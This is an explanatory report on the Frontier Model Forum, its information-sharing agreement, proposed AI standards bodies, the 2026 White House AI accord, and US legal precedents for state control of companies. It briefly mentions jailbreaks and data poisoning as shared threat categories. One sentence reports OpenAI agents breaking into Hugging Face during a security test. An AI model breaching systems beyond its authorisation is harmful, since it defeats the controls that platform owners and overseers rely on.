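# What Would Happen to the Frontier Model Forum if Its Member Labs Came Under State Control

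## The Frontier Model Forum and how AI companies share safety practice

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit through which AI companies share information about the dangers of their most advanced systems and develop common ways to test and safeguard them. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This report treats all six as frontier labs, meaning companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside the Forum, they compete for customers, researchers and computing power.

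The Forum is an industry safety body, through which competing companies share safety information or agree on safety practice. Such a body seems to need at least several member companies and the freedom for them to decide what they tell each other. A government that took control of the frontier labs, or merged them into one program, would remove one or both of these conditions. In the United States this is still hypothetical, though less remote than when the Forum began. In the second half of 2026, the White House considered a federal watchdog for frontier models, had the leaders of six companies sign a set of safety promises, and put the director of national intelligence in charge of following up on them. Whether the Forum could outlast a takeover depends a good deal on what it does for its members now.

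### Founding and members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on July 26, 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its output. Earlier that month, President Biden had brought seven AI companies to the White House to announce voluntary safety promises. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum on May 20, 2024, and all six of its current members were among those seven companies.

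The founders announced an executive director in October 2023. In February 2024 the Forum became a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. The institute, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Forum is private, but it has dealt with the government for most of its existence.

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum gave it three mandates: to set up channels for sharing information, develop best practices for the industry, and advance the science of AI safety. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 quotes the first mandate as covering sharing "among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders". Although this included governments from the start, the sharing has so far been between member companies.

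### Five functions of an industry body

Industry bodies do several different jobs, and a change that ends one job may leave another untouched. It helps to separate five:

- sharing information, when one company passes on to its competitors what it has learned about a hazard;
- agreeing on practice, when companies settle on common methods, definitions or thresholds;
- funding research that no single company would pay for, or that looks more credible when several do;
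- checking members, which means finding out whether they do what they agreed to do, with some consequence if they don't;
- speaking for members to governments and the public.

Two familiar kinds of organization combine these jobs differently. A trade association represents the common interests of companies in one industry, so its main job is speaking for members, and most of the other jobs are optional. A self-regulatory organization is an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and can discipline them, usually under a government agency. Its main jobs are agreeing on practice and checking members.

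The Forum fits neither description well. It shares information, agrees on practice and funds research. It occasionally speaks for its members, in rather technical terms. Nothing in its published work amounts to checking them.

### The information-sharing agreement of March 2025

The Forum's most distinctive work is a voluntary information-sharing agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes it as the first of its kind. All six current members had joined the Forum by then. The fullest public account of how the agreement works is a brief published on May 12, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Information must meet several conditions before one company can share it with another.

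A company must first choose to share it. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum mentions no duty to disclose anything in particular.

The item must then fall into one of three categories. The first is vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that let someone defeat a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and data poisoning, which is the planting of corrupt examples in a model's training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who is trying and how. The third is capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and acting autonomously.

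A prompt that gets a lab's model to give advice on growing a pathogen belongs in the first category. Evidence that a particular group is trying to break into the lab's systems to reach the model belongs in the second. A finding that the lab's next, unreleased model knows much more about pathogens than the last one belongs in the third. Most other complaints about AI fall outside the scheme. The Forum calls the scope "deliberately narrow" and leaves more general problems to existing channels.

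Companies share qualifying items through what the Forum describes as legal and technical architecture, which it built to protect their intellectual property and to keep the exchange within antitrust law, the US law against agreements that restrain competition. The brief does not explain who at the Forum handles an item, whether recipients learn who sent it, or how quickly they receive it. The Forum aims to get items to the teams inside each company that build defenses against the risk in question.

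The last hurdle concerns use. A recipient may apply what it learns only to purposes on a fixed list of nine:

- threat detection
- safe development of models
- incident response
- model evaluations
- safeguards
- safety research
- internal safety guidance
- monitoring systems
- assessment of the company's own vulnerabilities

A company may, for example, generate artificial training data to close a safety gap that a competitor has pointed out, but it may not use the tip to build a better product. The members probably wanted such a list because a warning that a new model has become dangerously good at hacking also reveals to rivals how capable the model is. No company would send many such warnings if the recipients could use them as market intelligence. The brief describes no penalty for breaking the rule, so the restriction seems to rest on contract and on all six members' wish to keep receiving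 information.

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test datasets for all members on dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that a student and an attacker might both ask. According to the May brief, the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

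Both documents are the Forum's own, and neither gives the number of items the six exchanged or describes a case in which a warning from one lab stopped an attack on another. It is fair to conclude that the channel exists, that companies use it, and that they value it enough to plan its extension, but how much it has improved safety is unknown.

The Forum plans to extend its sharing by trying it with frontier labs that aren't members, building more channels among companies and governments, and distributing tools that are too sensitive to publish.

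### Why sharing stays apart from reporting

The May brief distinguishes at length between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and the distinction matters for anything the government might do to the Forum's members. Information sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, and companies take part because they expect something in return. Incident reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event crosses a defined threshold, and normally because a law or order requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage, which the affected company leads.

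The Forum confines itself to the first. In slides of the same title, presented at a workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) two days after the brief, it says it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its reason, given in the brief, is that companies share less when they fear that sharing will expose them to a regulator's penalty, a competitor's advantage or a lawsuit. It warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, because participants will rationally respond by saying less. They would first stop sharing near misses and odd signals that fall short of an incident.

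Mandatory reporting could plausibly damage voluntary sharing, but the brief cites no case in which it did, and companies that dislike mandatory reporting have good reason to say it would. State control, meaning a government's power to decide what a company does whether or not it owns the company, would also affect the agreement directly. If the government that regulates one lab also runs another, it becomes hard to separate what the first lab tells the second from what it tells its regulator.

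### Common practice, grants and a public voice

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The earliest, from October 2023, explains red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weak points. Later ones discuss how to measure the computing power used to train a model and how to test models before release. Several cover safety frameworks, the documents in which a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous and commits to precautions once a model has them. The 2026 briefs have moved toward AI agents, tests in several languages, and whether a model's written reasoning can be used to monitor it.

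Eight of the 18 brief titles contain the word "preliminary", "emerging" or "early". These words suit a young field and documents that are only advice. The Forum has disclosed no penalty for members that ignore a brief, but shared vocabulary does put some pressure on them. Once six companies describe their thresholds in the same terms, a company that leaves a term out can expect to be asked why.

The most recent addition to that vocabulary is a severity scale for jailbreaks, which Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10 in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws and decide which to repair first. The scale makes sharing more useful because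 a recipient of many jailbreak reports needs to know which ones matter most. People outside the membership could also adopt it without joining.

The Forum has also addressed copying by Chinese competitors, where safety and commercial interests are hard to separate. On February 23, 2026, it published a brief on adversarial distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers without the owner's consent. In April the White House described attacks of this kind by Chinese labs. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, a later presidential memo directed the defense secretary and the head of the National Security Agency to work with "willing private-sector companies" on protecting frontier models from theft and replication.

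Distillation costs the copied company money and may also strip out safeguards, so the company's owner has reason to want it stopped. The government has reasons too. The interests of the labs and the state are probably closer on distillation than on any other subject, and the state has begun to build its own channel for dealing with it.

The Forum funds research through the AI Safety Fund, which began its first round of grants in April 2024. The Forum turned to grants on risks involving both AI and biology in June 2025 and announced more recipients in December 2025.

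The Frontier Model Forum has published no inspection, score or reprimand of any member. Its closest publication is an August 2025 technical report on third-party assessments, which describes agreed practice for how outsiders might examine a lab.

The Forum has spoken for its members more often. The list has five public comments and one appearance before Congress, at a House homeland security subcommittee hearing on AI security in June 2026. Four of the comments answered NIST or the office that became CAISI, on topics such as misuse of models with both civilian and military uses, chemical and biological risks, testing standards, and the security of AI agents. The fifth concerned the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. This is a modest record for a body whose members include some of the largest companies in the world. The chief executives themselves made the industry's most important deal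 with the government, in September 2026.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Plans for a second, stricter industry body also emerged that September. They date back to July 14, 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization that oversees US brokerage firms. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

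The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes how the AI version would have worked. Companies would hand over a model up to thirty days before its release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because able testers and large amounts of computing power are expensive. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

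The federal version then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李's Chinese-language account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the order. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government went any further.

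OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun working on an AI standards body. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on September 24 that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Press coverage up to December 6 did not report a launch.

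李 gives the fullest list of what the Authority would do. It would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have made, certify auditors, and set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. The working group had not settled whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, and some in the group doubted that CAISI had the resources for the work ahead, but nobody had worked out how the two would divide the labor.

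Membership was also undecided. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or the many developers of open models, although the standards might later apply to any of their models that crossed the threshold. Candidates under discussion for the top posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on the list.

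Nobody has explained how the Authority would enforce anything, which weakens the comparison with FINRA. FINRA can discipline a broker because a federal agency backs it. A body that three companies set up on their own has only the power its members give it, and a lab that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. Writers at the Council on Foreign Relations also note that outside testers currently see a model only when the company lets them, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. A body that depends on such permission can examine only what it is shown.

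They also raise the opposite worry. A body with early access to every leading model would soon hold findings that matter to national security and that foreign spies would badly want. If it were poorly protected, the findings would leak, but if it were drawn too far into the security apparatus, it would become, in their phrase, a "bespoke, intelligence-community subsidiary". FINRA has not had this problem because brokerage examinations don't produce military secrets. This suggests that an industry body that really checks frontier labs would itself attract state control, whether or not the state took control of its members.

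The plan also has more ordinary opponents. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Another critic, who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organization.

The three labs, all members of the Forum, planned to put checking in a separate body and leave the Forum as it was. The reports don't explain why. One likely reason is that Meta also belongs to the Forum and its chief executive opposed the federal version, so turning the Forum into an enforcer would have meant persuading him. Another is that the Forum's sharing agreement depends on members speaking freely, which they might not do to an organization that could also punish them.

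### The Joint Commitment of September 29, 2026

Five days after the news of the Authority, the companies and the White House produced a looser agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. On the same day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. Trump signed the accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

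Zuckerberg, whose opposition had helped to stop the federal watchdog, seems to have been the accord's main author. According to reporting collected by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Microsoft and Amazon had people at the lunch but did not sign. Four of the Forum's six members signed the accord, along with two companies from outside the Forum.

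The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control: internal controls that monitor its models and keep them from breaking into technical systems, an internal team that makes sure those controls work, an independent outside auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that makes sure any problems the auditor finds are fixed. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, credits that incident with setting off the whole safety push.

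Trump called the accord "morally binding", a fair description since it carries no penalties. The companies agreed that it might in time make sense to turn the steps into law. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and industry norms, according to the Chinese state broadcaster's report, 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026). That last commitment drew little attention, but agreeing on practice is the Forum's own work. If the meetings happen, four of the Forum's members will be doing the same work in a separate group hosted by the White House, without Microsoft and Amazon.

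The government has since created a body to help implement the accord. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. By the middle of the month, the force had started work and told the labs to report incidents and rogue behavior, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Forum keeps this kind of one-way reporting out of its own channel, which now operates alongside the government's.

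On December 3, after a meeting between the task force and the six companies, the White House published deadlines in a statement on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, the companies choose their own auditors, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines don't apply to Microsoft and Amazon, which never signed.

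## When a company counts as a state entity

The White House deadlines of December 2026 did not make the Forum's members any less private. A government that wanted more than voluntary pledges could get it in several ways, some of which would disrupt the Forum far more than others. The best known is nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company, but a state can also run a company without owning any shares.

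A state entity is an organization that is part of the government, or that the law treats as part of it for some purpose. Government control doesn't settle whether a company is one. American courts have denied that status to a company under near-total federal control, and granted it to one that Congress had declared was not a government agency.

### Six forms of state control

The last two columns of this table matter more to the Forum than ownership does, because the Forum depends on having several members who can speak freely.

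| Form of control | Who owns the company | Who employs the staff | Who decides what outsiders hear | Separate from rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share stake | Mostly private investors | The company | The company's managers | Yes |
| Order under the Defense Production Act | Private investors | The company | The company's managers, within the terms of the order | Yes |
| Conservatorship | Shareholders, who lose their say | The company | The conservator, or managers acting with its permission | In law, yes |
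| Temporary possession | Private investors, who can claim compensation | The company or the government, depending on the order | The government's operator | Only if the government chooses |
| Government-owned corporation | The state | The corporation | A board that the state appoints | Only if the state keeps several corporations |
| Government department | The state | The state | The head of the department | No, if the department absorbs the rivals too |

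In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a Supreme Court case about Amtrak, Justice Antonin Scalia traced federal minority stakes in companies back to 1791, when Congress authorized the government to buy a fifth of the stock of the first Bank of the United States. For the second Bank, in 1816, Congress added the right to appoint five of the 25 directors. In August 2025 the government took roughly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. A shareholder in that position can vote and object, but can't stop the company from warning a competitor about a jailbreak.

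The size of a stake doesn't always reflect how much control the government has, though. In 2025 the government also obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in a frontier lab could in principle let the government veto what the lab tells its rivals.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 works through orders. Under it the president can require a company to accept contracts that serve the national defense and to fill them ahead of its other business. The government can also use the Act to demand information about an industry. President Biden relied on that power in October 2023, when he ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Either kind of order leaves the owners, staff and managers in place and adds a particular duty, so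 the Forum's channel could carry on around it. (A separate part of the Act lets companies make voluntary agreements with one another under government supervision.)

A conservator is a person or agency that takes over management of a troubled company to restore it. Congress has provided for conservators of banks and mortgage companies but has passed no equivalent law for AI developers.

Under temporary possession, the government operates a business itself, usually in wartime and with the expectation of handing it back. President Truman tried this in April 1952, when he seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. He kept the companies' presidents on as operating managers who answered to the Secretary of Commerce. Two months later the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. That ruling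 would be an obstacle for a president who tried to seize the frontier labs by decree.

In a government-owned corporation, the state holds the shares and chooses the board. The US government has usually founded such corporations itself, but under a 1902 law it bought the Panama Railroad Company, which New York had chartered in 1849. It kept the charter and had the Secretary of War elect all 13 directors. During the First World War, Congress created corporations for grain, ships and spruce, among other things, and the government dissolved them afterwards. By 1945 there were 58 government corporations, and Congress, which thought they were out of control, prohibited new ones without its specific authorization.

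If the state makes a company part of a government department, the company stops existing as a separate entity. Its researchers become government employees and need official approval to publish. If the state has also absorbed the company's rivals, the researchers from all of them become colleagues. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, is a small example of AI specialists working on these terms.

The table's order is approximate. A conservator may control a company more tightly day to day than the president controls a government corporation, but judges are more likely to treat the corporation as part of the government. The reason comes from a legal dispute over a billboard.

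### Amtrak's billboard and the Lebron test

Michael Lebron made billboard displays about public issues. In November 1992 he signed a contract to show one on a billboard in New York's Penn Station. Amtrak had the right to approve advertising there, and it rejected his display because it was political. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which restrains governments and not private companies, so his case depended on whether Amtrak counted as part of the government.

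Eight of the nine justices agreed that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose. Scalia, writing for them, held that a corporation has that status when:

- the government creates it by special law;
- the purpose is to further governmental objectives;
- the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors.

Amtrak met all three conditions. Congress created it in 1970 to keep passenger trains from disappearing. The president appointed six of its nine directors, and the Secretary of Transportation selected two more by voting the government's preferred stock.

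Scalia looked past the corporate form because governments could otherwise use it to escape the Constitution. Louisiana, he wrote, could bring back segregated trains by running them through a state-owned Amtrak. He also made clear that government-held shares alone don't make a company part of the government. He contrasted the corporations that the government controls with Comsat, a satellite company that Congress set up in 1962, which had private shareholders and only three presidential appointees among its 15 directors. He also distinguished Amtrak from a company in the "temporary control of the Government", such as a private corporation whose stock the federal government comes to hold.

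That distinction matters for the frontier labs because Congress created none of them. If the Treasury bought every share of Anthropic, the purchase would meet the test's third condition only if the government meant to keep control, and it would not clearly meet the first. The Court did not need to decide such a case. In practice the distinction may make little difference, because the 1945 restrictions mean that a lasting nationalization would probably need an act of Congress, and that act could easily supply both the special law and the public purpose.

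Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, partly because Lebron had told the lower courts that Amtrak was private. She would have asked only whether the government had influenced this particular decision, and she thought it had not. The advertising policy dated from the privately owned Pennsylvania Railroad, and an Amtrak vice president had applied it without direction from the board. Her approach is still useful for companies that are plainly private. Under the earlier cases she relied on, a private company's act becomes the government's when the government coerces it. If an official ordered a lab to withhold a warning from the Forum, the lab might therefore remain a private company while that one act counted as the state's.

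### Private for one purpose, public for another

Amtrak's status came up again in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). This time a trade association argued that Amtrak was private. Its members, mostly freight railroads, own much of the track that Amtrak uses. In 2008 Congress had given Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration joint authority to set performance standards, including limits on the delays that host railroads cause. The association argued that Congress could not let a private company help regulate its own industry. A federal appeals court agreed, relying on Congress's statement that Amtrak is not an agency of the government.

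The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion relied on who controlled and funded Amtrak rather than on Congress's label. The Secretary of Transportation held all the preferred stock and most of the common stock. The president appointed seven other directors, and the executive branch believed that he could remove them at will. Congress required a route between Louisiana and Florida, capped the directors' pay, and had provided more than $41 billion in subsidies over 43 years. The Court therefore treated Amtrak as governmental in its role of helping to write the standards. It sent the remaining constitutional objections back to the lower court.

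The ruling left intact the principle behind the railroads' complaint, that Congress may not give regulatory power to a private company. Meta or an open-model developer could make the same argument if Congress ever gave a body like the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI binding power over labs that had not joined. The body's sponsors would then have reason to want a federal agency to oversee it, as the SEC oversees FINRA, or to accept that it had become governmental itself.

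Neither case made Amtrak part of the government for every purpose. In *Lebron* the Supreme Court held that Congress's label is decisive on matters that Congress controls. The label determines whether Amtrak must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, and it can deprive Amtrak of the government's immunity from lawsuits. It can't determine whether Amtrak must respect citizens' constitutional rights. Congress has also applied some agency requirements to Amtrak. The Freedom of Information Act covers Amtrak in any year when it receives a federal subsidy, and Amtrak must have an inspector general.

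Whether a nationalized lab could stay in the Forum would therefore depend on which statutes Congress applied to it, not on nationalization alone. Congress could write those statutes to allow or bar membership.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The closest American precedent for the government suddenly taking control of an industry's leaders is in mortgage finance. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, package them into securities and guarantee investors against default. On September 6, 2008, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) placed both companies in conservatorship with the consent of their boards, according to the agency's history, *Conservatorship*. Their guarantees and debts then came to $5.3 trillion, as much as the publicly held debt of the United States.

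The agency's director, Lockhart (2008), described the takeover to a House committee less than three weeks later in *The Conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*. FHFA had assumed the powers of both companies' boards and managements, appointed new chief executives, stopped dividends and stationed its own staff at both headquarters. Yet the companies opened as usual on Monday, September 8. Their contracts remained in force, and they kept reporting quarterly results to the securities regulator, as other listed companies do.

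Lockhart immediately halted all political activity, including lobbying, at two companies that had run some of the best-funded lobbying operations in Washington. The conservator needed only one sentence to end this work, which corresponds to an industry body's function of speaking for its members.

The boundary of the ban was never very clear. Nearly ten years later, American Banker's *Fannie Mae advocacy ban doesn't stop lawyer from pushing views* reported that the specific restrictions were still not public. People familiar with the matter said that Fannie Mae's general counsel, Brian Brooks, had been meeting people inside and outside the Trump administration to build support for releasing the companies from government control. The company replied that it did not lobby and only answered questions from "customers, industry groups, and similar stakeholders" about the effects of policy proposals.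 Whether or not Brooks was lobbying, the reply shows that the company considered factual exchange with its industry permissible.

In October 2011, three years into their conservatorship under the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both took part in the annual convention of the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade association for lenders. Grob (2012) examined the spending in a report for FHFA's inspector general, *Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's Participation in the 2011 Mortgage Bankers Association*. The companies registered 90 employees and sent 84 more to Chicago for meetings around the event. They spent $607,501 in total, including $80,000 for Freddie Mac's sponsorship and $60,000 for Fannie Mae's. FHFA hadn't reviewed any of this beforehand, because it regarded attendance as a normal operating decision that it had delegated to the companies.

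Congress and the press objected to the spending, and in December 2011 FHFA's acting director barred sponsorships without prior approval and told the companies to generally stop paying for meals. The companies could still attend when their business required it. Grob also found that one company had chosen its level of sponsorship partly by guessing what the other would pay, so the two were still competing for visibility at a trade show even though they had the same conservator.

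It is harder to establish whether either company was a dues-paying member of the association. Grob's report mentions registration discounts for members but does not identify the recipients. The companies' participation in the association's technical work is easier to trace. The Mortgage Industry Standards Maintenance Organization (MISMO), which writes the data standards for electronic mortgages, described itself in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission as a nonprofit subsidiary of the Mortgage Bankers Association. In November 2024, MISMO announced the results of elections to the committees that help govern it. A Fannie Mae employee won a seat on the ten-member residential committee, and employees of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac took two of the three seats on the commercial committee. Both companies had by then been under a government conservator for 16 years.

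This is encouraging for the Forum's work of agreeing on practice, but the analogy is imperfect because mortgage data standards are public and FHFA had no security reason to keep its companies away from them. A conservator of a frontier lab would have to consider whether discussing safeguards could reveal something to a foreign spy.

The separation between the two companies also depended on the people in charge. Bill Pulte, who became director of FHFA in 2025, appointed himself chairman of both. *‘Very problematic’ disclosure of ‘confidential competitive’ data between Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* (Slodysko, 2025) describes, from internal emails, how Fannie Mae's head of marketing, acting on Pulte's behalf, gave Freddie Mac confidential figures that October on the prices Fannie Mae offered individual lenders. A senior vice president called the disclosure a problem, and the general counsel wrote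 that such information should "never be shared". They feared the two companies would be accused of colluding to fix mortgage rates. Both officials and the chief executive lost their jobs within weeks.

The executives' alarm makes sense only because the companies were still legal rivals. One man had authority over both sides, so the pricing data was shared anyway. If the state took over the labs, the Forum's list of permitted uses would face the same pressure from a common controller.

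Fannie Mae did not become a state entity in the constitutional sense either. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), a consultant claimed that the company had ended her work because she spoke out. A federal appeals court applied the *Lebron* test and held that Fannie Mae was not a government actor because the conservatorship was temporary in nature, however long it had lasted. Fannie Mae's staff were not federal employees, and Grob noted that federal travel rules did not apply to them. The company remained private even though Lockhart had taken all the powers of its board and managers.

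### Washington and the AI companies in 2026

The first serious talk of federal ownership in frontier AI came in June 2026. On June 5, Trump said the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one proposal, a Public Wealth Fund, OpenAI would have donated shares to the government. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Public stakes now had support at both ends of American politics, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026).

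By July 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) pointed to the conflict this would create for a government that also regulates the companies. Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), published on July 6. None of the controls in the September accord involves ownership.

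A 5 percent gift would belong in the top row of the table. The companies' managers would still decide what to tell the Forum, and the gift would fall far short of making a lab part of the government under *Lebron*. It would, however, affect the government's incentives, because as a part-owner the government would gain when the companies' value rises, but as a regulator it sometimes has to lower that value.

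The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic came closer to actual control. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act and to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would push military contractors away from it. He chose the label, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic sued.

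It is uncertain whether the Act could have done what Hegseth wanted. Its core power is to make companies accept contracts and prioritize them, which is different from ordering a company to remove a product's restrictions. A court would have had to decide how far the power extends. The episode did show that officials were willing to consider compulsion over a single company's safety rules, and that they could hurt the company without taking control of it.

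October's Super Intelligence Force doesn't fit any row of the table. It holds no shares, and the labs' pledges are voluntary. The companies still make the decisions, so this is not state control, but they make them knowing what happened to Anthropic in February.

### The arguments over nationalization

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government takeover in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that no startup could protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, that superintelligence would determine military power, and that a private chief executive should not command it. An elected government at least has a chain of command, courts and a legislature. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working in a secure facility.

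He did not think this required literal nationalization. The labs might join a national effort more or less voluntarily, through contracts or a joint venture, much as defense companies work for the Pentagon now. This would disrupt the Forum almost as much as a transfer of shares, because researchers in a secure facility can't call a rival about a jailbreak, whoever owns their employer.

The case for public stakes is that if AI concentrates wealth in a few companies, a sovereign fund with shares in them would spread some of it. The fund could do this without any board votes, so the public could share in the profits without affecting the Forum. People on both sides of the ownership debate tend to confuse sharing the profits with controlling the companies.

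Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, tentatively argued against a single project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They worried most that it would concentrate power. Several competing labs limit what any one of them can do, and a government that controlled the only project would have few rivals and few outside witnesses. They were unconvinced that centralizing would better protect the models from theft, since a single large project would be a more attractive target, and they thought it might spur China to race harder.

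Their objection applies most directly to a merger of the labs, which a government could avoid by owning several labs and keeping them separate. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are a test of that approach. For 17 years the law kept them separate, with their own staffs and secrets. Then a regulator who chaired both companies got one company's pricing data to the other by email.

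## The argument that the Forum would end, and what survival would mean

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept their names, staffs and seats on technical committees under their conservator, but lost their lobbyists almost at once. Whether their cooperation with the rest of the mortgage industry survived depends on whether one counts the technical work or the lobbying. Whether the Forum survived state control would also depend on the definition, because an industry safety body can lose some functions and keep others.

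### Four tests of survival

- **Existence:** the organization is still there, with members, staff and money.
- **Function:** someone still does the Forum's work, whoever that is.
- **Candor:** people at one lab still tell people at another things that embarrass their employer or might help a competitor, early enough to be useful.
- **Independence:** the body can say something the government dislikes and carry on afterwards.

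The Forum's grant program has already outlived the organization that ran it. The Meridian Institute ran the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund, until it announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum then took over the fund and awarded a second round of grants worth more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients.

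A hypothetical case shows how the Forum could pass some tests of survival and fail others. Suppose the government takes control of OpenAI and Anthropic but leaves the other four members alone. The Forum still meets and publishes its briefs on schedule, but a security officer now reviews what the two labs' people plan to say, and the jailbreaks they share are ones everybody fixed months ago. The Forum has kept its name and most of its visible functions, but its discussions are no longer candid, and outsiders could not detect the change.

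Suppose instead that the government merges all the research teams and closes the Forum. Researchers who used to exchange notices vetted by lawyers now work together, and one of them can mention over lunch that the safety training on the new model isn't working. They speak more candidly with each other than they did through the Forum, but none of them may talk to the press.

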